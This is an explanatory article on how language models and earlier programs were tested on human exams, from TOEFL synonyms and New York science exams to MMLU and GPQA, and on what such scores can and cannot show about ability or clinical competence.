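# AI benchmarks from elementary-school tests to graduate-level exams, and what the scores show

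## What an exam score means for a person and for a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue the text a user gives them. Some benchmark questions come from exams that schools, universities and licensing bodies write to grade, admit or license people. Researchers began giving language systems such questions in the 1990s, starting with vocabulary. They moved on to school science and reading comprehension, and in the 2020s to admissions tests, professional exams and questions that require graduate training.

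Most readers know roughly what kind of person passes a medical licensing exam, so they can infer a good deal from a person's pass. The meaning of a program's pass depends on whether they want to draw conclusions about its performance on those exam questions, its performance on similar questions, some general ability, or its ability to do a doctor's work.

The academic level of the tests rose unevenly over the period. For example, a test of grade-school arithmetic came out a year after a set of tests that included professional law and medicine.

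| Year | Test | School level | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants | University admission | Which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word |
| 2017 | RACE | Middle and high school (English exams in China) | Questions about a short passage |
| 2018 | ARC | Grades 3 to 9 | Multiple-choice science questions |
| 2020 | MMLU | Elementary school to professional | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
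| 2021 | MedQA | Medical licensing | The diagnosis or treatment for a patient described in a paragraph |
| 2021 | GSM8K | Grade school | Arithmetic word problems with several steps |
| 2023 | SAT, LSAT, GRE and AP exams, in OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4 | Admission to college, law school and graduate school; college-level courses in high school | Full exams, some with essays |
| 2023 | GPQA | Graduate | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
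| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | Graduate and specialist | Short-answer and multiple-choice questions across many fields |

### How a language model takes a test

The tester sends the model a question as text, or as an image if there is a diagram, usually with an instruction such as "end with the letter of your chosen option". For a multiple-choice question, a program extracts the letter from the model's response and compares it with the answer key. Essays need a grader, either a person or a second language model with a marking scheme. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, point out that human exams often depend on professionals to grade such answers, such as attorneys for the bar exam, and that a tester cannot easily reproduce their judgement across many models.

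Testers usually start a fresh conversation for each question, so the model carries nothing over from one to the next. They also decide whether it may search the web or run code, how long it may work on a question and how many attempts it gets. Two scores on the same questions can therefore come from rather different test conditions.

Test developers call a single question, such as "Which organ produces insulin?", an item. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing. It is 25% when each item has four options, so a model that scores 40% is only 15 percentage points above chance. A percentile compares a score with those of a group, called the reference population, such as all students who finished high school in a given year. A candidate at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of that group. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME),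 a US professional body, has a separate term, "user norms", for figures based on whoever took a test in some period. If many of those people are retaking an exam they failed, an ordinary score will get a misleadingly high percentile.

Benchmarks rarely have a reference population. At best they have a human baseline, which is the score of a described group under stated conditions, such as twenty chemistry doctoral students with web access and half an hour per question. Over time, benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the leading systems all score so near the maximum, say between 97% and 99%, that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training material, or in what it can look up during the test. A typical source is a revision website that prints last year's paper with solutions.

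A construct is the ability or trait that a test's makers set out to measure, such as reading comprehension. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A test can therefore be called valid only for a specific interpretation or use. For example, a mathematics test may be valid for placing pupils in next year's course even if no one has shown that it identifies good teachers.

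Philosophers do not all agree on what validity is a property of. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two accounts. In the first, it is a property of the test itself, which is valid because the trait it measures causes the score. In the second, it is a property of the argument from a score to a conclusion. They consider the two compatible and use the second, which suits the question of what we can conclude from a model's exam result.

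### Why the score is informative about a person

The questions on a medical licensing exam matter only as a sample of what a doctor needs to know. NCME defines a test as a device that obtains "a systematic sample of a test taker's behavior in a specified domain". For a licensing test, specialists first identify what the occupation requires and then choose questions that cover those requirements. Someone who correctly answers 80% of a well-chosen sample would probably answer about 80% of the questions that the examiners left out.

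Sampling only supports conclusions about how a candidate would do on other questions, though. Concluding that the candidate can treat patients depends on what examiners know about people. Medical students can answer questions on heart failure because they have spent years in lectures and on wards, where they also learned a great deal that the exam doesn't test. A person would find it very hard to learn the answers without learning much of the rest. Jabbour and colleagues point out that board exams come at the end of a course of training, so a pass implies the training.

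The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has the best evidence about what its scores mean, and medical AI researchers have borrowed it more than any other exam. All 50 state medical boards accept it, according to USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*. The American Medical Association's *USMLE® Step 1 & 2* describes its three parts, or Steps. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to work under supervision, and Step 3 covers the knowledge and decision-making a doctor needs to care for patients independently.

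*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the licensing exam records of 1,744 doctors to 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. Each patient had one of five common conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. After adjusting for the patients' age and illnesses and for several features of the doctors and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). Since 2.7% of patients in the sample died, that is about one and a half fewer deaths per thousand patients.

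The effect is small, and the study is observational. It was conducted by researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which administers the exam and controls access to its scores. The study also compares licensed doctors only with each other, so it cannot show how people who failed would have done. Still, it links exam scores to something important outside the exam. The 2018 British study *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found a different link, between poor results in postgraduate exams and later professional sanctions.

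Other evidence is less favorable to the exam. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on the first two Steps and supervisors' ratings or other assessments of students. It also cites a study that found no correlation between Step 1 scores and the progress of first-year hospital residents, and adds that a multiple-choice exam can hardly measure work ethic or the ability to deal with people. Even for people, then, the link between scores and performance is modest and depends on the outcome chosen, but researchers have measured it over many years and in large numbers of people.

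### What a model's score lacks

None of those figures applies to a language model, because they were all measured on people. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) describe the USMLE as a proxy for human readiness that examiners refined over decades by watching human candidates. They see "no compelling reason" to assume that it serves the same purpose for models. Yet they found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams.

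*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the objection with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died. The paper identifies two separate problems that can arise when a model takes a human test. First, the test's makers calibrated its items on a population that does not include models, much as the population for which the SAT was built does not include young children. Second, the trait being measured may not exist in the model in the form the test assumes. In either case, the test still produces a score, but the score does not have its usual meaning until someone checks it again for models.

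One can accept this and still think benchmarks are useful. Sühr and colleagues describe the opposing argument, based on work by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they rank methods reliably, whatever the scores measure. The standard example is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order.

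That defence works well for leaderboards but helps little with exams, because passing depends on the absolute score, and the absolute scores changed. Sühr and colleagues also note that the rankings are stable among models with the same training data. Human candidates have not been trained on that data.

The model might do very well with patients, since a missing link is no evidence that it would do badly. But its exam result cannot settle the question the way a medical graduate's result partly does.

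### Four claims, and a model that passes a licensing exam

Suppose a model has passed all three Steps of the USMLE. Someone might cite the result as evidence for any of four claims: (A) the model does well on these questions; (B) it would do well on new questions of the same kind; (C) it has the general ability that the score signals in a person; or (D) it can do the work for which the exam qualifies people.

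Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar ladder of inferences and write each step as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Anyone drawing the conclusion has to state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Claim A needs the least evidence. The score supports it if the answer key is right and the tester reports the conditions: whether the test included the items with images, whether the model could search the web, and whether the result is from one attempt or the best of several. If a person graded free-text answers, it also helps to know that another person graded them the same way.

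The reasoning for claim B is statistical. Let xᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if not. The score on n items, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, estimates the model's expected score on a fresh item from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this inference. The items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is usually easy to meet. With a score of 80% on 300 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4.5 points either way. Contamination breaks the first condition, and adding items from the same leaked pool doesn't fix it. The natural evidence for claim B is a score on a new form of the exam, written after the model's training cutoff (the date after which nothing entered its training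 data) and kept off the internet until the test.

Claim C first requires specifying the ability, since "medical knowledge" and "diagnostic reasoning" are different constructs. The model should then do well on very different tests of that ability, for example when it has to name the diagnosis without a list of options. The format may matter a lot. Alaa and colleagues saw the accuracy of their models fall as they added answer options to MedQA, though some of that fall is expected because a guess is less likely to be right. A high score on another medical benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmark scores tend to rise together, and Sühr and colleagues warn that the common cause could simply be the amount of computation used in training. They would also want measurement invariance, which roughly means that a person and a model of equal ability should show the same pattern of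 right and wrong answers.

Claim D is the one that patients and hospitals care about, and even a person's exam score supports it less than people tend to assume. Passing the exam is not enough to get a licence. According to *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), students normally take the first two Steps before they graduate and the last during hospital training, and the boards also consider physical, mental and moral fitness. The boards require supervised practice too. FSMB's *State Specific Requirements for Initial Medical Licensure* lists minimums such as one year for US graduates and two for graduates of foreign schools. A model that passes the exam has met one of several requirements, and a person who had met only that one could not see patients independently.

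Direct evidence for claim D has to come from the work. Alaa and colleagues show one way to get it. They matched MedQA questions to real records from a large hospital, ten patients per question, in which the doctor's plan named the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer. They then estimated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

If the exam question were a perfect guide, α would be 1. In their trial, which used models that newer ones have long since overtaken, α was well below 1 and only modestly above the models' overall accuracy on the records. They concede that a shared answer may be a poor measure of how similar two cases are. They also found that the exam questions focus more on diagnosis than treatment, while real notes mention far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision.

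Results on patient records don't show how using the model affects patients, so the evidence would also need to include trials in which doctors or patients use it and researchers track what happens to the patients. Freiesleben and Zezulka list further conditions for deploying the model: the rule for acting on the score should reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, be fair across groups, and not cause damage elsewhere in the system.

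The four claims don't have to be established in order. A hospital that tests a model on its own discharge summaries can support claim D for that task alone, without taking a position on claim C. Alaa and colleagues still see a practical use for exam questions, because privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to share records, while anyone can run a public benchmark. They propose that hospitals compare a model's benchmark results with its performance on their own patients in-house, and publish only how well the benchmark predicted that performance.

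## The record on school-level questions, from vocabulary tests to grade-school mathematics

### Synonyms and analogies

The earliest of these results came from psychology. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) tried to explain how schoolchildren learn ten or more new words a day when teachers explain very few of them. They suspected that children infer much of a word's meaning from the texts in which it does and does not appear, and they wrote a program to test how much could be learned from that information alone.

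The program used a method called Latent Semantic Analysis and learned from an encyclopedia for young students. Landauer and Dumais made a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each of 30,473 articles, and recorded how often each word occurred in a short sample of each article. They then compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that reduces the number of columns while losing as little information as possible. Each word ended up with 300 numbers. Two words that occur in similar articles get similar numbers, even if no article contains both. To answer a TOEFL item, the program took the numbers for the given word, a, and those for each option, b, and computed

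cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

It chose the option with the largest value.

On 80 retired TOEFL items, the program scored 51.5, or 64.4%, while applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6. The program's score includes a quarter of a point, the value of a guess, for each of six items with words missing from the encyclopedia. Compressing the table to 300 numbers per word raised the program's score, after a correction for guessing, from 15.8% to 52.5%.

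An applicant with that score can usually also follow a simple lecture, but the program ignored word order, so it could not have told "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Landauer and Dumais offered a cautious reading of their result, that the statistics of word use contain much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions, and a bolder one, that people learn in a similar way. The score itself supports only the cautious reading. There was a little evidence for the bolder one, since the wrong options that the program rated as close also tended to be the ones students picked (a correlation of 0.44).

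Six years later, in *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems*, Turney, Bigham and colleagues combined Latent Semantic Analysis with an online thesaurus and two programs that counted how often words appear together on web pages. They used 351 synonym questions from outside the TOEFL test to set each component's weight, and the combined system got 97.5% of the TOEFL items right. They called the test set "solved" because, with only 80 items, no later system could do significantly better.

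They proposed SAT analogies as a replacement. The candidate has to match a relation between words, as in "mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood." No reference book lists such relations the way a thesaurus lists synonyms. Turney and colleagues collected 374 of these questions, each with five options, from SAT preparation books and websites. Their first system scored 45% on 100 questions they had set aside, compared with 20% for guessing.

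The following year, Turney (2004) reported 56% on all 374 questions in *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*. For a pair such as quart and volume, his program searched about 50 billion words of web text for short phrases containing both words, such as "volume in quarts", and counted how often each of 4,000 connecting patterns occurred. It did the same with near-synonyms such as gallon and liter, compressed the counts, and compared pairs by their cosines, in a run that took nine days.

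The "human level" in his title was an estimate of 57%, because nobody had given students those 374 questions. In *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* (2003), Turney and Littman took the mean verbal SAT score of college-bound seniors in 2002, worked out what percentage of verbal questions a student with that score answers correctly, and assumed that analogies are about as hard as the other verbal questions. The estimate could be off in either direction, but two pieces of evidence suggest it may be too high. Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) cites a suggestion that analogies are somewhat harder than the rest. The program also did ten points better on the 190 questions from official SAT papers than on the others, so the unofficial questions may be harder than the real exam, perhaps for students too. The program's 95% interval was 51% to 61%, so it seems fair to say only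 that it did about as well as an average applicant.

The College Board dropped analogies from the SAT in 2005, but the 374 questions stayed in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, reports that the model scored 65.2% when the prompt included several solved examples and 53.7% when it included none. GPT-3, a far larger system built sixteen years after Turney's program, therefore beat it by nine points with examples and fell slightly short of it without them. Unlike Turney's program, which could only compare pairs of words, GPT-3 could also write essays and translate.

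### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

Synonym and analogy questions made up a small part of the exams they came from. In April 2011 Noriko Arai, a professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, launched a project to pass an entire exam with software called the "Todai Robot", after the short name for the University of Tokyo. According to Fujitsu, whose laboratory worked on the mathematics, the plan was to score high marks on the multiple-choice national Center Test by fiscal 2016 and to reach the University of Tokyo's admission threshold by fiscal 2021. The university's own exam requires written answers.

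Separate teams wrote the programs for each subject. The mathematics program translated the text of a question into formulas and passed them to a solver. The physics program simulated the situation described in the question and chose the option closest to the simulated outcome.

In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's sub-directors, explained that an elementary school exam would be harder for a computer than a university entrance exam, because it relies more on common sense. His example was working out how many days a factory needs to build 12 cars if it builds 3 a day. He thought integrals would be far easier for a computer, since it has no concept of a car or a factory. His colleague Tetsunari Inamura described a children's science question in which butter holds beans to a metal rod, a candle heats one end, and the pupil has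 to say in which order the beans fall off. Inamura expected that a program good enough for the University of Tokyo would still be unable to answer it, and that the project would afterwards have to "move up" to elementary school.

The software did better than most human candidates on the multiple-choice stage. In a 2015 mock exam it scored 511 points, against a national average of 416.4 (SoraNews24, 2015). It was strong in history and weak in Japanese, English and physics. Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam* gives the 2016 result as 525 out of 950, with a standard score of 57.1. The Japanese scale has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the software was ahead of roughly three quarters of candidates if the scores follow a normal curve. The University of Tokyo reportedly required at least 80%, or 760 points.

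Fujitsu (2016) reported a score of 62 out of 100 in physics. It acknowledged that people had helped set up the simulations, but expected that existing technology could automate this step.

In November 2016 the team gave up on getting its robot into the University of Tokyo. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the overall result had barely changed in a year, and quoted Arai's explanation that AI is bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". This was probably right about the project's own methods, but it quickly became outdated as a view about AI in general. The National Institute of Informatics (2019) announced that a system by the telecommunications company NTT had scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the 2019 Center Test. English was one of the subjects that had held the robot back. Between 2024 and 2026 testers gave general-purpose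 language models the University of Tokyo's own exam.

### Aristo and the New York science exams

In 2014 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, launched Project Aristo to answer grade-school science questions. The first version scored well below 50% on multiple-choice questions for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old.

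Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, set out why they thought school exams were a good measure of AI. Anyone can understand them and anyone can compare the result with a person's. They range from simple lookup to questions that need a model of the situation, so researchers can make gradual progress. And because teachers wrote them for another purpose, they are a more natural sample of problems than puzzles that AI researchers invent, which tend to share one format and invite tricks that work on that format alone. Clark and Etzioni insisted that programs take the questions exactly as written. (Some of the Tokyo teams had annotated or modified theirs.)

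They admitted that a search engine can answer some questions on such an exam, such as which part of a plant produces seeds. Word statistics are not enough for others, such as which surface would be best for fourth-graders' roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Programs that rely on which words occur together get this wrong because "graders" are also machines that smooth gravel roads. Answering correctly requires knowing that skating needs a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

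At that point Aristo scored 75% on fourth-grade questions, 63% on eighth-grade questions and 41% on twelfth-grade questions from the Regents exams, New York's state school exams. All the questions were multiple choice and had no diagrams. The institute had opened a public contest on eighth-grade science in October 2015, which drew more than 700 teams and ended with a best score of 59.3%. Descriptions of Aristo's later progress usually start from that figure, although Aristo's own 63% on the Regents questions is the more natural comparison.

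Three years later, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions and over 83% on the twelfth-grade ones. By then Aristo combined the answers of eight programs, called solvers, which worked on each question independently.

Three of the solvers used word statistics. One searched a large collection of text for a sentence that resembled the question plus an answer option, another measured how strongly the question's words were associated with the option's, and the third used a list of scientific terms to link the question to the option. Three more were designed to reason, by connecting facts extracted from text into a graph, checking whether retrieved sentences implied an option, or working out how an increase in one quantity affects another. The last two used BERT and RoBERTa, neural networks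 trained on large amounts of text to predict missing words.

The researchers trained the BERT and RoBERTa solvers further, first on RACE, a set of English exam questions from China, and then on several thousand science questions. For each new question, the solver received retrieved sentences, the question and one answer option at a time, and scored each option. These two solvers contributed most to the result, and the retrieval and reasoning methods that the institute had spent most of the project developing now added comparatively little.

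#### What the 91.6% covered

The eighth-grade test set had 119 questions, so the score means 109 correct answers, with a 95% interval of about five percentage points either way. A larger problem is that Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which Clark and colleagues say in a footnote make up only about 25% of the eighth-grade exam. Another 25% are multiple-choice with a diagram, and the remaining half need a written answer, nearly always about a diagram.

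The "A" in the title of Clark and colleagues' paper applies to only a quarter of the exam's questions, on which Aristo scored 91.6%. If every question counted equally and Aristo got no credit for the rest, it would have scored about 23% on the whole exam. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions with diagrams would have raised that to 29%. New York's standard is 65% on the exam and laboratory work combined. Clark and colleagues note that Aristo's score would earn a distinction if the state's scale applied to their subset alone, but that full science requires substantially more.

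#### The checks

Within that quarter, the researchers tested several ways the score could have been misleading. They first ran Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its question sets. It averaged 92.8% on the fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams. These results are good evidence that the team had not simply tuned the system to its own collection, but weaker evidence against contamination, because New York publishes its old exams and some of these may have been online before RoBERTa's developers gathered their training text.

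They also trained a version that saw only the answer options. A program can score well without the question if, for example, test writers tend to make the right answer longer. This version got 38% overall, compared with 25% for guessing, so the options contained some clues, but far too few to explain scores around 90%.

Finally, the researchers added four wrong options to each question, selected as the most likely to fool Aristo. Even after retraining on such questions, Aristo scored about 10% lower on average. Extra wrong answers shouldn't much affect a pupil who knows that particles move faster when iron melts, so the drop suggests that Aristo sometimes picked the best-looking option without a firm basis for it. But it kept most of its accuracy, and together the checks make a decent case for claim B, that the system would answer new questions of the same kind.

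#### Davis's objection

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had raised a different objection in 2014, when Aristo was just starting. Examiners write for people, so they leave out whatever every candidate already knows. They don't ask whether you can fit a watermelon into a bag by folding it, or whether you can still see the moon after you shut your eyes. But in Davis's words, which Clark and Etzioni quote, "none of this knowledge can be assumed in AI systems". A high score might therefore mean much less for a machine than for a child.

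Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test this knowledge indirectly. One of their questions describes a student who reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking and asks which property she can identify. To choose "shape" over "color", a test-taker has to know that touch reveals shape, that seeing color requires looking, and that a bag full of objects contains those objects. They also argued that researchers who write their own common-sense questions will test their own idea of common sense.

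The reply works only if a program cannot reach the right option in another way, and later tests of Aristo produced some evidence for both sides. The 2019 team tested it on simple skills it had not been specifically trained on. It scored 94% on questions with "not" in them. When a question was changed from "negative effect" to "positive effect", for example, it got both versions right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team also tested counting, with questions such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. Aristo scored 6%, which is worse than guessing, because it slightly favored "three", which was rarely the right answer.

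No eighth-grader who scored 91.6% in science would fail that question. Clark and colleagues accepted that exams are only a partial test of machine intelligence and, like Davis before them, named counting and reasoning about time among the things exams don't directly test. They also reported that Aristo could do these tasks almost perfectly after training on them. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to use such a system. But an eighth-grader doesn't need that training, so the exam score still doesn't show that Aristo has the abilities of a student with the same score.

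### ARC and GSM8K

While Aristo was still improving, the same institute turned its questions into a public benchmark. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), released in 2018 and unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, contains 7,787 science questions for grades 3 to 9, nearly all with four options. It has an Easy set of 5,197 questions and a Challenge set of 2,590. A question went into the Challenge set if two simple programs, one based on retrieval and one on words that occur together, both got it wrong. Keeping only the questions that chosen AI systems answer wrongly is called adversarial filtering. It removes questions that a search engine could answer, but it also makes the set's difficulty depend on the weaknesses of those two programs.

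When the Challenge set was released, none of the systems its makers tested did significantly better than guessing. Five years later, in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which was not a science program, scored 96.3%.

GSM8K took even less time. OpenAI released it in October 2021 as a set of about 8,500 word problems, with roughly 1,000 reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A typical problem might be to work out how many bags a baker fills if she makes four trays of twelve rolls, sells thirty and packs the rest in bags of six. The answer is a number, with no options to choose from, so guessing would score close to zero.

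OpenAI's best result at the time was about 55%. To get it, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the practice problems, had it write many solutions to each test problem, and used a second trained model to select one. In 2022 Google's model PaLM reached 58% without that training, with a few worked solutions in its prompt. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, less than a year and a half after the benchmark came out, and by 2024 leading models scored around 95%.

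The number of steps probably explains part of both the early difficulty and the fast rise. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that errors are independent. It then solves a problem with k steps with probability

P(correct) = pᵏ.

If a problem takes five steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 59% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve 90%. Real errors are not independent, and a model may notice and fix one, but the calculation shows why a small gain in reliability per step can produce a much larger gain in the score on multi-step problems.

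OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's practice set. Those problems differ from the test problems, so training on them is not the same as seeing the test answers. But the same people wrote both sets in the same style, which makes GPT-4's score weaker evidence of how well it solves arithmetic problems from elsewhere. Researchers have since rewritten GSM8K questions to test whether models' scores hold up on less familiar problems.

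### Machine progress and school grades

Children normally learn to solve word problems, such as how long a factory needs to make twelve cars, years before they take the SAT. AI programs progressed in a different order. In 2004, Turney's program matched the estimated average of college applicants on SAT analogies, but ten years later the first version of Aristo got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions for nine-year-olds right. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, came out a year after MMLU, which includes professional-level questions.

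Aristo's 75% on fourth-grade science in 2016 is higher than the 56% Turney's program got on SAT analogies. The order appears only when the scores are compared with people's. A person who gets 56% on SAT analogies has done about as well as most, whereas a fourth-grader who misses half of the simplest questions is struggling.

The dates also reflect what researchers chose to work on. Fourth-grade science may have come late partly because few people had tried it, but Clark and Etzioni wrote after two years of dedicated work that no system came "even close" to passing a full fourth-grade exam. Miyao and Inamura had considered both levels in 2013 and judged the lower one harder. The release date of GSM8K shows only that OpenAI thought the problems worth testing in 2021. The 55% score is better evidence of their difficulty, since reaching it took a model of GPT-3's size, thousands of practice problems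 and a second model to check the work.

Within a single subject and format, school grade predicted difficulty for a while. Aristo's scores in 2016 fell steadily from fourth to eighth to twelfth grade, and in 2019 it still did better on the eighth-grade questions than on the twelfth-grade ones. Across subjects, grade did not predict difficulty. A question's grade reflects how much teaching it presupposes, but the early programs' performance depended more on how much of the answer they could recover from existing text. Encyclopedias and web pages contain plenty of evidence about which words are synonyms. They are much less likely to contain the answer to a word problem with newly invented numbers, even if a nine-year-old can solve it.

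## How graduate-level benchmarks are built, and how scores on them rose

### MMLU

MMLU, a 57-subject benchmark from 2020, measures how much a language model has learned from its training text about subjects that people study. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that models had caught up with people on two earlier collections of language tests within about a year of each one's release. Other tests of the period covered common sense that almost every child has. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test subjects that people have to learn, from elementary mathematics to law and clinical medicine.

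Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE and the USMLE, questions from undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Each question has four options, and each subject has at least 100 test questions. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning salesmen off and is injured by an explosive charge that the owner has buried in the driveway. The test-taker has to decide whether the salesman can recover damages and on what legal grounds. The paper does not describe a separate review of the answers by specialists.

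Hendrycks and colleagues reported two human scores for MMLU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, based on the 95th percentile of real test-takers on the corresponding exams (around 87% for the USMLE) and on "an educated guess" where that figure was unavailable. Hardly anyone is at the 95th percentile in law, medicine and college chemistry at once, so 89.8% is best read as a guess at what a panel of strong specialists would score if each answered only in their own field.

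GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. The full model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion, did no better than guessing. But UnifiedQA, with only 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% after its developers had trained it further on other sets of questions.

GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, and, as with the school exams, a question's level was a poor predictor of whether the model could answer it. It got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. When prompted with PEMDAS, the acronym American pupils learn for the order of arithmetic operations, it listed the operations correctly but then answered that (1 + 1) × 2 is 3. Many of the elementary mathematics questions depend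 on the order of operations.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU would likely be an "enduring and informative goalpost". OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by mid-2024 the leading models of several companies scored about 88%. A few later models scored slightly above 90%, and developers began to replace MMLU with harder tests.

### GPQA

In November 2023 David Rein of New York University and his colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". They wanted questions that a clever person could not answer even with a search engine, so they could study how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Because the answers to existing exam questions are often online, the team commissioned new questions from 61 contractors who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry.

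A specialist wrote a question with four options and an explanation of the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled non-experts tried it. They were contractors from another field, so a physicist might get a question about organic chemistry. They could search the web freely but not use AI assistants. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question, and on average they spent over half an hour.

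The payments were designed to encourage questions that were clear to specialists but hard for non-experts. Writers earned one bonus when the specialists got their question right and another when the non-experts got it wrong. The people answering also earned bonuses for correct answers.

On all 546 questions the team collected, the specialists scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. The best GPT-4 setup the team tested scored 39%.

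#### Correcting for guessing

These three figures are easier to compare after subtracting what guessing contributes. Suppose that a test-taker knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. The expected score is then

s = k + (1 − k) × 0.25,

and solving for k gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

| | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
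| GPQA specialists | 65% | 53% |
| GPQA non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 on GPQA | 39% | 19% |

GPT-4's raw score is 60% of the specialists' score, but its corrected score is only about 35% of theirs. The correction also shows that half an hour of searching helped the non-experts very little. Their corrected score is 12%, almost the same as the 13% for MMLU's crowd workers.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts this partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer questions. Well-written wrong options can also attract people who half-remember the subject and push their scores below 25%, which makes their corrected scores negative.

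#### The specialists' score and the Diamond subset

Specialists answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. Rein and colleagues put the figure at 74% if one leaves out clear mistakes that the specialists recognized on reading the explanation. On the remaining quarter, either the specialist did not know that part of the subject or the question was faulty, and it is hard to tell which. So 65% is a fair measurement of how these specialists did, but it is probably too low as an estimate of how the best person for each question would do.

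The team kept 448 questions for the main set and selected 198 of them for GPQA Diamond. On each Diamond question, both specialists agreed with the writer's answer and at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. The specialists scored about 81% on Diamond rather than 100% because a specialist who had answered wrongly could still count as agreeing in some cases, for example after recognizing a clear mistake. Most GPQA scores that AI companies now publish are for Diamond, so they aren't directly comparable with the 65%, which comes from a different set of questions.

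In September 2024, OpenAI made a better comparison by recruiting people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, which they had played no part in selecting. They scored about 70%. OpenAI's model o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 78%.

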